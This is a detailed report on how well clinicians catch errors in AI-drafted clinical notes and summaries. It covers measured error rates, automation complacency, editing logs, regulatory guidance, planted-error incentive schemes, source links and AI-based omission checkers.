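A proper experiment, with rarer errors, would take much more of physicians' time, which may explain why nobody has run it. The 20 physicians in the portal-message study each saw four faulty drafts, for a total of 80 chances to catch an error. If only 5% of drafts were faulty, each physician would have to read 80 drafts to see four faulty ones. At 1%, each would have to read 400. If each review took as long as it did at Stanford, 400 reviews would take a physician 76 hours. Reviewers who skimmed would need much less time, but the experiment would then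 measure how well they catch errors while skimming.

An experiment could give each physician fewer drafts by recruiting more physicians. At an error rate of 1%, however, most of them would still need to read many correct summaries before the first error, because experience with a reliable tool is supposed to make them careless. Telling them the tool's accuracy, as Dell'Acqua did with his recruiters, takes less time but tests how they respond to a description of the tool rather than to experience with it.

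### The break-even rule at these miss rates

Even without that experiment, the measured miss rates limit how much damage complacency could do. If reviewers already miss two thirds of errors, their miss rate can rise at most 1.5-fold, so by the break-even rule any improvement that cuts errors more than 1.5-fold must reduce the number they miss.

In the portal-message study, 4 of 18 drafts were faulty, or 222 per 1,000. Physicians who miss two thirds of the faulty drafts would send 148 of them to patients. With a tool that made errors in fewer than 148 of 1,000 drafts, fewer faulty messages would reach patients even if physicians sent every draft unread.

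The table applies the rule to three miss rates. It assumes 1,000 summaries, an error rate that falls from 10% to 5%, and one error in each faulty summary. The fourth column assumes that the miss rate rises by 45%, the top of the range for each halving of targets in Wolfe's baggage pictures. The last column assumes that reviewers stop catching any errors.

| Study | Miss rate before | Escaped before | Escaped after, miss rate up 45% | Escaped after, nothing caught |
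|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 67% | 67 | 48 | 50 |
| Bedi and colleagues | 50% | 50 | 36 | 50 |
| Song and colleagues | 17% | 17 | 12 | 50 |

If reviewers already miss two thirds of errors, halving the error rate reduces the number that escape review, even if reviewers stop catching any. If they already miss half, that worst case leaves the number unchanged. If they miss only one in six, the same worst case would triple the number, and the error rate would have to fall at least sixfold to rule out an increase.

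A small department whose doctors know their patients may be in the bottom row, but the evidence suggests that chart summaries in general belong in the upper rows. Clinicians who searched for omissions with the source open missed half of them, and a doctor who skims a summary between visits without opening the notes probably misses more. If she misses 90% of errors, an 11% reduction in the error rate guarantees that fewer get past her, even if she stops catching any.

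The guarantee covers the number of errors but not their severity. Suppose a new version of the messaging tool spelled drug names correctly and gave current vaccination advice, but still overlooked the blood clot and the ketoacidosis. The number of errors would halve, and physicians would miss about half as many. But 15 of the 20 physicians would still send the child's parents advice about a stomach virus.

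If a hospital also produces twice as many summaries with the new tool, and its reviewers already miss two thirds of errors, the error rate must fall to less than a third of its old level for fewer errors to get past review even if reviewers stop catching any.

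## AI notes and summaries in daily use

The break-even rule compares an old error rate with a new one, and the examples so far assume that a new tool makes at most half as many errors. Few hospitals have measured whether their tools improve that much. Fewer still know how well clinicians check drafts in ordinary work, where there is no list of known errors to compare against.

### Whether the tools are becoming more accurate

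The clearest measured improvement is between two models that are now out of date, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) compared their summaries of the same 100 emergency notes from the University of California, San Francisco. Emergency medicine residents checked each summary against its note and found 10 of the GPT-3.5 summaries and 33 of the GPT-4 summaries free of errors.

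With GPT-4, the share of summaries that misstated something in the note fell from 36% to 10%, and the share with a fabrication fell from 64% to 42%, but the share with an omission fell only from 50% to 47%. If omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements, reviewers who checked both models' summaries equally carefully would have missed a larger share of GPT-4's errors.

A hospital would probably see fewer fabrications than the study did, because the university had removed details that could identify patients and GPT-4 sometimes filled the gaps with guesses. These guesses account for 15 of the 48 GPT-4 fabrications that the researchers sorted by type. The most harmful error in the study was also a guess of this kind, in which GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke although the diagnosis was migraine.

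A later study, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), compared AI and physician-written summaries of the same 100 hospital stays. Twenty-two attending physicians reviewed both versions without knowing which was which. They found an average of 2.91 errors in the AI summaries and 1.82 in the physicians', but rated the two about equal in overall quality. The analysis dates from July 2024.

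*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini et al., 2026) tested Epic's built-in tool for drafting the hospital course, which then ran on GPT-4o. Eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries from April 2025 without knowing which version was the AI's. They scored the two versions equally for correctness but the AI version lower for completeness. Both clinicians rating a pair would have trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.

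*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to a chart summary. Emergency physicians open their notes with a single sentence on the patient's history and complaint, and GPT-4o wrote such sentences from the records of an earlier hospital stay. Other emergency physicians, who did not know the source of each sentence, rated the AI's sentences 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the physicians' 3.40. But the raters could check the sentences only against those earlier records, so a true detail that the original physician learned at the bedside could have looked like an error.

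All three studies compared AI summaries with text written by physicians. The AI summaries seem to have improved, from clearly more errors than the physicians' text in 2024 to about equal correctness in 2025. The evidence is weak because the studies covered different kinds of summary, and because the typical Dutch summary scored 5 out of 5 for correctness whether AI or a physician wrote it, so a small difference would not show.

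Ambient scribes have compared poorly with clinicians. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) describes a test in which 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes on the same five standardized visits, and the AI notes scored as much as 23 points lower on a 50-point scale. The clinicians worked from audio recordings (UW Medicine, 2026), so their notes may have been better than the ones they write with a patient in front of them.

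None of these studies followed one product through its updates with the same raters and the same rules. A hospital would need such a study to put real numbers into the break-even rule.

### Why error rates disagree

*One note in three* counts errors in notes from commercial scribes as of summer 2026. Its researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three products and collected 565 notes. One AI model checked every note 12 times, proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each important error, and a third model settled disagreements. The remaining 618 errors affected 31.3% of the notes.

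Many of the errors concerned allergies, medications or invented patient identities, and two of the products described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls. A hospital's record system would normally supply identities and dates, and the rate is 24.8% when invented ones are excluded.

The strict standard lowered the error count. A physician on the research team, who did not know the panel's verdicts, agreed with 20 of 21 errors that the panel had accepted, but also judged all nine rejected errors in the sample to be real. Under the same strict instruction, one of the two models alone would have found errors in 27.8% of the sampled notes and the other in 54.8%. A hospital that replaced the model behind its audit could therefore see the measured error rate double or halve while the scribe stayed the same.

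Clinicians and software can differ even more in how many errors they find. *One note in three* also describes a 2026 preprint in which a vendor assessed its own scribe on 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The vendor treated these figures as lower and upper bounds on the true rate. If the higher figure is right, and the software caught everything the clinicians did, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes. If the lower figure is right, about three quarters of the notes the software flagged contained nothing a clinician would call an error.

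Some of the lowest published error rates are per sentence rather than per note. In one project cited in *One note in three*, 50 doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of 12,999 AI-written sentences. If fabrications were spread randomly across sentences, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

Two audits that count omissions per note found similar rates. In the census, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of 356 drafts from a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, where physicians rated drafts of notes on their own visits. The physicians also found fabrications in 11.5% of drafts. In 19 drafts (5.3%) they found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as an instruction, not part of the plan, to start aspirin for ankle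 pain.

Today's scribes may already leave fewer errors than their predecessors, however badly people check them, depending on which of these rates one uses. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites research on older speech-recognition software in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those are shares of notes, reviewers missed about one faulty note in eight. A new tool with such errors in fewer than 7.8% of its drafts would then leave fewer faulty notes even if nobody read them.

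The UC Davis scribe would pass that test at 5.3%. At the census's 31.3%, a scribe would pass only if reviewers missed fewer than a quarter of the faulty notes. The first comparison makes the scribe look better than it should, because "serious harm" is probably a narrower category than "clinically significant".

### What clinicians notice and what they change

The UC Davis figures come from July and August 2024, when 31 physicians who volunteered for the pilot used the scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 4.7% of the drafts, usually within hours of the visit. Nobody else compared the drafts with a recording, so errors that the physicians overlooked did not count. The 5.3% is the rate of serious errors that physicians noticed when asked to look, and the true rate may be higher.

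The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, with individual physicians' averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%, and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. The unedited notes do not necessarily reflect carelessness, because the physicians had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they rated. They edited many more notes than they judged to contain errors.

If physicians were no more likely to edit a note with a serious error than any other note, about 0.8% of the 7,545 notes, or 60, would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. If they had read every draft properly, the number would have been close to zero. Taylor and colleagues report the ratings and the edits separately, so their data do not show which estimate is closer to the truth, or how many serious errors remained in notes that physicians did edit. In the portal-message experiment,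 many errors got through in edited drafts.

In another pilot, reported in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians assessed 494 of their own notes. They said 21.1% had needed no editing and rated accuracy 4 or 5 out of 5 for 86.6%.

The best evidence on AI discharge summaries in daily use comes from a ten-week pilot on a general medicine unit at Stanford Health Care, described in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). From August to October 2025, software running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted hospital courses overnight and emailed them to the attending physicians, with a link from each statement to its source note. Eleven physicians handled 384 discharges and used AI text in 57% of the final summaries.

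Reviewers who gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts reported omissions in 25, factual mistakes in 20 and fabrications in 2. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm. Fabrications were much rarer than in GPT-4's emergency summaries, but omissions were still the most common error. No model could have avoided some of these omissions, because the event happened after the overnight draft or the laboratory result was not in the notes the software read. A physician who knows about these gaps can look for the missing information.

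The physicians chose which drafts to comment on, and gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they did not use. If the unused drafts were worse, the feedback understates the error rate. The pilot mainly measured the harm that unedited drafts could have caused, so it does not show which errors the physicians left in the summaries they signed.

Surveys also leave out errors that users don't notice. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Among these users, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of their documentation, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. Nearly all the documentation was corrected by 41% of users, and a tenth of it or less by 16%.

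The doctors who reported the fewest errors may have simple consultations or a good scribe, or they may miss errors because they don't read the drafts carefully. Doctors most often reported errors in consultations with several people in the room (38%) or with patients who had complex histories (35%), where an overlooked error would be hardest to spot later.

### Why an edit is not a corrected error

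Physicians edit drafts for many reasons. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analyzed edits from 30,000 encounters that clinicians had documented with a commercial scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one edit that the scribe's input does not support. A clinician may add a laboratory result that arrived later or an observation never spoken aloud. Such edits improve the note without correcting a mistake by the software.

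Clinicians also edit drafts for tone. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians who replaced part of a draft added words expressing uncertainty more often than they removed them. Some may have been correcting a draft that overstated a diagnosis, and others may prefer cautious wording.

Whether clinicians mostly cut or add text also varies. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), clinicians mostly deleted, merged and reorganized text. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, by contrast, doctors added a median of 50 words per note across 248 notes and deleted a median of zero. These drafts may have contained few fabrications, or the doctors may have added what they remembered without questioning what was already there.

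Editing a note does not necessarily improve it. In a simulated study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care physicians reviewed notes drafted by an AI or by other clinicians. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances, counting both types of notes. Independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans after editing.

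### Editing time over months

Complacency is likely to grow with experience, so a hospital needs logs that cover many months of use to detect it, but such logs are rare. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital documentation and administration, and only one gave even limited evidence on whether use continued.

In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues followed 1,295 clinicians at the health care company Capio in Sweden from April 2024 to October 2025. The median editing time was 93 seconds per note, and it did not fall significantly after each clinician's first two months. At face value, this is evidence against growing complacency.

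However, the main analysis left out 138,196 notes with a recorded editing time of zero. The log measures the time between a clinician's first and last change, so it records zero both for a doctor who reads a draft for two minutes and finds nothing to change and for one who approves it unread. If more clinicians had stopped checking altogether, the median for the remaining notes might not have moved. Clinicians may also have discarded some of the excluded notes or edited them later in the record system.

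The study's result is hard to apply elsewhere for two reasons. The software makes clinicians wait through a review period before they can transfer a note to the record, so checking may decline less than it would with other products. Three of the six researchers also work for the vendor, although a researcher with no ties to the company did the statistical analysis.

An American log has a similar gap because the analysis excluded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 14 emergency departments where clinicians could choose a scribe for each note. The study measured editing time from the first keystroke or cursor placement after the first draft and stopped counting during pauses of more than a minute. Clinicians spent about as long editing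 AI notes as their own (a median difference of 0.17 minutes).

Doctors who spend as long editing AI notes as their own may still check the AI notes too little. A doctor editing her own note has already thought about each sentence, but she is seeing the AI's sentences for the first time.

Total documentation time is even less informative. Among 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, those who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. That total includes both typing and checking, so a drop in either could explain the difference. Time can also fall while drafts remain poor. In a study of rehabilitation discharge summaries cited by Wang and Wang, the median completion time dropped from 23 minutes to 10, but 9 of 11 sampled summaries contained an error that a therapist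 had to verify.

The logs are even less useful for judging whether clinicians checked chart summaries. Most of NYU Langone's clinicians never copied a summary into a note, so there was usually no edited text to compare with the draft.

### Better drafts or less checking

*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports that physicians revised their documents 1.36 times on average before they had AI help and 1.26 times afterward. The researchers took this as a sign that AI had not harmed the documents. The change did not differ significantly from that in a control group, and even a real decline could mean either that the drafts had improved or that physicians had stopped looking for mistakes.

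Wang and Wang also note that low edit rates may reflect good drafts, superficial review or automation bias. The average edit rate also depends on who uses the scribe. If half of a clinic's doctors change 5% of the words and the other half change 35%, the average is 20%. If the heavy editors then stop using the scribe, the average falls to 5%, although the remaining doctors edit as much as before. A scribe that learns the headings its users prefer would also reduce edits without becoming more accurate.

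Taylor and colleagues propose that hospitals monitor the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes for early signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant, but their own figures suggest this signal would be weak. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error and physicians correct 70% of these, they correct serious errors in about 37 of every 1,000 notes. If they stopped correcting these errors entirely, the share of unedited notes would rise from 14.9% to at most 18.6%, and by less if they still edited some of those notes for style. A software update could easily cause a larger change.

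To separate the explanations, a hospital needs data that move differently under each.

| Measure | Drafts improve, checking stays the same | Drafts stay the same, checking lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text that clinicians edit | Falls | Falls |
| Errors that an independent reader finds in drafts | Fall | No change |
| Errors that an independent reader finds in signed notes | Fall | Rise |
| Share of draft errors that clinicians correct | No change | Falls |
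| Share of summaries for which clinicians open a source note | No change | Falls |
| Reading time per summary | No change | Falls |

The last two measures are easy to collect because record systems can log which notes a clinician opens and for how long. They are harder to interpret, because a doctor who admitted the patient has less need to open the notes, and a sensible reviewer checks less as drafts improve. Both measures could therefore fall while fewer errors reach patients, so only the independent counts can show how a change in reviewing behavior affects errors.

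To measure the share of errors that clinicians correct, an independent reader has to compare the source, the draft and the signed version of the same note. That share can fall because of complacency, but also because a better model leaves only subtle errors, so the reader should record the type of each error.

Such an audit takes more work as drafts improve. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in the detection rate from 70% to 35%, a hospital needs about 30 draft errors from before the drop and 30 from after it. If 5% of drafts contain an error, that takes about 600 drafts from each period, and if 1% do, about 3,000. Stanford's clinicians needed 11.4 minutes per review to look for omissions. At that rate, reading the drafts from one period would take 114 hours if 5% contain an error and 570 hours if 1% do. Those clinicians still missed half of the omissions, so a single reader would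 also undercount the errors unless the hospital had planted them.

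## Rules and tools meant to keep review effective

Audits measure how well clinicians check AI drafts, but they don't improve the checking. To improve it, health agencies have issued guidance and researchers have proposed tools. Most of the guidance concerns ambient scribes, so hospitals have to work out for themselves how it applies to chart summaries.

### What official bodies ask of the reviewer

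In its issue brief, AHRQ warns that clinicians can serve as a final filter only if they review AI output well and consistently, which they do not always do. AHRQ also notes that hospitals often buy AI to lighten clinicians' workload, but clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit.

AHRQ's issue brief, which is not binding, also raises a concern about memory. People remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read, so a clinician who leaves the note to a scribe may remember the consultation less well, and she checks the draft against that memory.

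The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (ACSQHC) says in its *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) that clinicians must review every AI output for accuracy, ideally during the consultation or as it ends. It warns of automation bias and, as a remedy, says clinicians must "always critically evaluate AI outputs". In its *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) on ambient scribes, the commission tells clinicians to look for hallucinations and missing information and to "mitigate automation bias", but does not explain how.

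ACSQHC also asks clinicians to investigate when an output contradicts their intuition and to report an AI scribe whose summaries are getting worse. Clinicians' intuition rarely catches an omission, because missing information doesn't contradict it. Complacency is more likely to grow when summaries are getting better, and the commission doesn't give clinicians a specific task for that situation.

The share of Australian general practitioners who use AI scribes rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025, according to surveys cited in Digital Trends' *Australian government warns doctors over AI scribing tools*. The Victorian Department of Health (2026) has since issued a minimum standard for scribes in the state's public health services.

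NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires hospitals to make sure that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. NHS England also asks for regular audits of clinical notes, and for hospitals to collect and analyze their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Unlike advice to stay alert, an audit can find errors that clinicians missed, whatever the cause.

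The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), relies even more heavily on clinicians. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published in the summer of 2026, sets out which scribes count as medical devices. Software intended only to transcribe or summarize consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review is not a device. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* confirms that software intended to support diagnosis or treatment is a device.

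BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports objections that this leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess. The Royal College of Physicians, in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, adds that classification depends on the purpose a manufacturer states, so regulators may treat similar products differently because they are marketed differently. The College also notes that suppliers previously had to register a scribe as a low-risk device to join the NHS list of approved products.

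In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In its 2022 guidance on this law, the FDA warned that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the condition is part of the law itself. It requires only that clinicians be able to check the basis, so a developer could partly meet it with source links that nobody opens.

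Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, it also generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A summarizer that does not count as a medical device will probably fall outside the article.

AHRQ describes complacency, while the Australian commission, the FDA and the EU refer to automation bias. The MHRA's exemption assumes that a clinician reviews the output. Making reviewers aware of a bias is a weak remedy. In the mammogram experiments by Kunar and colleagues, pledging to do their best did not help people find more cancers.

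These rules suit documents that a clinician signs. NHS England can ask a doctor to approve a scribe's note before it enters the record, but doctors don't sign off on the chart summaries they read before a visit.

### Planted errors

Airports have long tested their screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was fictional if she raised the alarm, or that she missed one if she cleared the bag. Supervisors learn each screener's detection rate, and screeners see threats far more often than they otherwise would.

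The system records how many planted threats screeners catch, but it cannot show whether they find more real weapons, because these are too rare to count. Planting a few threats may also not be enough to undo the prevalence effect. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed 30% of the cancers planted in their ordinary workload. The DiagnosUs users who missed fewer cancerous cells had practiced on a mix in which half were cancerous.

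Yin and colleagues propose planting errors to give reviewers a reason to check. In their scheme, the employer makes the AI produce a wrong output on a random share ρ of tasks, called sentinel tasks. A reviewer earns a bonus b for each sentinel she corrects. She knows the planting rate but not which tasks are sentinels, so she has to decide how much effort to put into checking before she knows whether there is an error to find.

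A random spot check pays her for a correct output, and an accurate AI nearly always gives her one, whether or not she has read it. A sentinel always contains an error, so she earns nothing by approving it unread. Yin and colleagues show that a risk-neutral reviewer chooses the effort e at which

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises her chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is how much that effort adds to her burden. The AI's own error rate does not appear in the equation, so if the AI improves while the employer keeps the planting rate and the bonus the same, she works as hard as before.

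In the earlier example, full effort on one summary costs the reviewer $5 worth of time. She catches 70% of errors if ρ × b is $7.

| Share of summaries with a planted error | Bonus per planted error caught | Bonuses paid per 1,000 summaries | Planted errors missed per 1,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $700 | $4,900 | 3 |
| 2% | $350 | $4,900 | 6 |
| 5% | $140 | $4,900 | 15 |
| 10% | $70 | $4,900 | 30 |

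Under accuracy pay, the hospital needed about $698,000 per 1,000 summaries to sustain the same detection rate when the AI's error rate was 1%. Sentinels cost far less because the hospital pays only when the reviewer catches a planted error. In the table, planting errors less often costs the same and puts fewer false statements in front of clinicians. But a risk-averse reviewer will value a rare $700 less than frequent payments of $70, so the bonus would have to grow faster than the table shows.

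The scheme has not been tested on human reviewers. Yin and colleagues report that it cut the budget for labeling survey and protein data by about 70% to 80%, but they calculated the labelers' effort from their model. In data labeling, a sentinel costs little more than a wasted label, so the best planting rate under their formula can be high. It is 24% if full effort costs $0.50, each task has a fixed cost of $1 and the bonus is $3.

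No hospital could put errors into a quarter of its patients' summaries, because doctors might act on them. A doctor who reads a false statement that a patient has no drug allergy may prescribe within a minute. If she signs the statement into a discharge summary, other clinicians may copy it before anyone withdraws it. Airport screening avoids this problem because a planted threat disappears from the screen as soon as the screener decides, and the passenger's bag never contained it.

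Suppose that 1% of 1,000 summaries contain natural errors and that, without planted errors, reviewers catch only 7% of them, as in the example where their pay stayed fixed. They miss about nine errors. If the hospital plants errors in 5% of the summaries and so raises detection to 70%, reviewers miss only three natural errors but also 15 planted ones. The hospital would have to withdraw at least nine of those 15 before they did harm just to avoid making matters worse, and it would have caused any planted errors that remained.

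Software can hold back a draft discharge summary until the doctor signs it, then reveal and remove the planted error. There is no similar point at which to remove an error from a summary that a doctor reads before a visit. Hospitals could instead plant errors in the charts of former patients, much as Evans and colleagues did with old mammograms. That works for staff who review the charts of patients they don't know, but a doctor would notice a patient she had never treated.

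Yin and colleagues suggest making sentinels hard to recognize by altering a correct output or reusing a past AI mistake that somebody has corrected. Omissions are hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, a panel of AI models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. It rejected the others mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts in their notes appeared in more than one place.

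Hospitals can also use planted errors to measure how often clinicians catch errors, and fewer are needed for this. If a hospital plants errors in 2% of drafts, it gets 30 known errors in 1,500 drafts and needs no readers to find them. An audit would have to cover about 3,000 drafts to find 30 natural errors at a rate of 1%. To use planted errors this way, the hospital has to assume that clinicians catch them as often as natural ones.

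No published study appears to have used planted errors to improve or track how well clinicians detect mistakes in AI summaries when errors are rare. The mammogram study measured radiologists' detection when 1% of cases were cancers, but it was not designed to show whether planting improved detection.

### Links from each statement to its source

Source links make a suspicious statement quicker to check. In Lijo's model, how long a reviewer should check depends partly on the average time it takes to find an error, which is 5 minutes in his example. The table shows what the reviewer would do if links cut that time to 1 minute and nothing else changed.

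| AI error rate | Checking time without links | Errors missed without links | Checking time with links | Errors missed with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 8.5% | 4 minutes | 1.7% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 85% | 1 minute 45 seconds | 17% |

When errors are common, links save the reviewer time. When they are rare, links make checking worthwhile again, so she spends longer on each summary and catches far more errors. In both cases, a fifth as many errors escape as without links. This is the best theoretical argument for links, but it assumes she uses them.

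The closest study with physicians is *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025). It used GPT-4o to summarize the earlier notes of patients admitted to hospital with heart failure. The model extracted items on a fixed list, such as past heart procedures and medications, and combined them into a summary with references to the source notes at the bottom. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, alternating between the full record alone and the record plus the summary.

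Physicians took 9.45 minutes per patient and answered 86.7% of questions correctly with the summary, compared with 10.30 minutes and 88.1% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Physicians who used the summary for more of the questions finished faster, but they may have turned to it when the answers were easy to find.

When physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, although they could open the record at any time. They liked the references, but several wanted to hover over a statement to see its source instead of scrolling to the bottom of the summary each time. The references may have reassured some physicians who never followed them.

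The study cannot show how the references affected error detection, because no group had summaries without them and the researchers planted no errors. Physicians who had the whole chart but no summary got about 12% of the questions wrong, which sets a realistic standard for an AI summary and its reviewer.

Physicians who feel personally responsible for a text may check all of it, and links then save them little time. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an editor that placed each section of an AI draft beside a graph of the patient's data. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports for patients with chronic diseases. They changed about 8% of the content and raised one minor concern, but did not rate the tool as faster than writing the reports themselves.

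Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox, because the physicians felt they had to verify everything however accurate the drafts were. This is only slight evidence that physicians resist complacency. Each reviewed eight reports in a study of the tool, hardly enough to get used to it. The physicians rated the time they saved on a scale, but the researchers did not time them or measure how many errors they caught.

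Links cannot show what a summary leaves out, and the physicians in Verma's study seem to have understood this. They relied on the summary alone for 82.7% of questions about past heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of questions about reasons not to give ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drugs. Answering questions about reasons not to give a drug often means knowing that something is absent from the record.

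A fixed list of required items helps more. If every heart-failure summary must have a line on drug allergies, a blank line shows the reader where to look. Zhang's software likewise stated when data were missing instead of guessing. But a line that wrongly reads "none recorded" is worse than a blank, and a list for heart failure does not require the software to include a kidney-transplant assessment.

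Neither study measured how many errors clinicians catch with links when errors are rare.

### Software that looks for the errors

A second AI model can compare a draft with its source and flag problems. The usual method is to give the model both texts and ask whether the draft is faithful and complete. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of this method on intact notes and on notes from which they had removed one fact. Among the versions that gave a score, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes-or-no versions that also asked about completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but about 32% of the intact ones.

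They attribute this to the question. A model asked whether anything is missing has no text to examine, whereas a wrong dose is there on the page. They therefore replaced the single question with a series of smaller tasks:

- list the clinically important facts in the consultation transcript without seeing the note
- remove unsupported or duplicate facts and grade the rest by severity
- check whether the note contains each fact
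- flag the note if any fact graded critical is absent

This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the intact ones. It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical. A model given the same steps in a single long prompt, with enough computing time to follow them, flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of intact ones. The stepwise procedure's 2.7% false alarm rate is based on three flags among 112 intact notes, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 8%.

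The stepwise checker also identifies the fact it flagged as missing, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, which a clinician can check in seconds. The single prompt gives only a score, so the clinician has to reread the whole note. But the single prompt costs less than five cents a note, about a tenth as much as the stepwise checker when there is one note per consultation.

Flags from either checker lose value as errors become rarer, just as medication alerts do when most are unimportant. The table applies the benchmark rates to 1,000 notes and assumes at most one omission per note.

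| Notes with an omission | Real flags, stepwise checker | False flags, stepwise checker | Share of its flags that are real | Share of real flags, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 37 | 23 | 62% | 51% |
| 5% | 12 | 26 | 32% | 24% |
| 1% | 2 | 27 | 8% | 6% |

Auditors have found omission rates close to 15% in notes from today's AI scribes, so the stepwise checker might be useful now. If the rate fell to 1%, a clinician would have to follow up about 12 flags to find one omission, and the checker would miss three quarters of the omissions.

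Performance on real notes is less certain. Fox and colleagues also ran the checkers on 261 notes from commercial scribes and found that no threshold set on the benchmark carried over. The single prompt flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10. On the benchmark, more than 90% of the intact notes scored 10, but only 55.8% of the commercial notes with no verified error did, so this rule would have flagged the other 44.2%. After the researchers reset its threshold, the prompt again did better than the ordinary checkers. A hospital would need its own carefully audited notes to set such a threshold, and might have to repeat the work after each summarizer update.

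Both methods usually miss a finding that is left out of the examination section but still mentioned in the conclusion. The stepwise checker flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged 7%. The severity grades are also debatable. A physician on the research team regraded ten facts that the stepwise checker had treated as critical, and agreed with it on one at first and on six after seeing more context, though all ten seemed clinically important. Chart summaries would be harder to check than these notes, because their source may be thousands of notes instead of one consultation.

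A checker can also make clinicians careless about the notes it does not flag. If 5% of notes have an omission, about 3.9% of the unflagged ones still have one, so an unflagged note is only slightly safer than average. Suppose clinicians miss half of the omissions on their own, as at Stanford, and fix every omission that the checker flags correctly. If they search the unflagged notes as carefully as before, they miss about 38% of all omissions. But if they trust the checker so much that they miss more than 66% of the omissions in unflagged notes, they do worse than they would without it. Older software for reading mammograms could make readers less accurate in the same way when they relied on the absence of a flag.

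Researchers have tested clinicians with such marks only where errors were common. In the Stanford study by Bedi and colleagues, which was one of these tests, any gain could have been due to chance. Fox and colleagues tested the software but not clinicians using its flags.

### Checking the riskiest items, and a random sample

If clinicians have time to check only part of a summary, they could check the items where an error is most likely to cause harm. A doctor might always compare the allergies, drug doses and blood thinners with the record and read the rest without checking. Zhang and colleagues argue for selective verification of this kind, including software that flags the sections where its confidence is lowest and lets doctors approve a report section by section. Their editor already had a box for confirming medications.

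Comparing these items with the record can also expose omissions if the doctor starts from the record, for example by reading the patient's allergy list and checking whether the summary includes each allergy. Fox's stepwise checker works the same way, replacing an open question about what is missing with a specific question about each fact. No study appears to have tested whether clinicians who work in this order catch more omissions in AI summaries.

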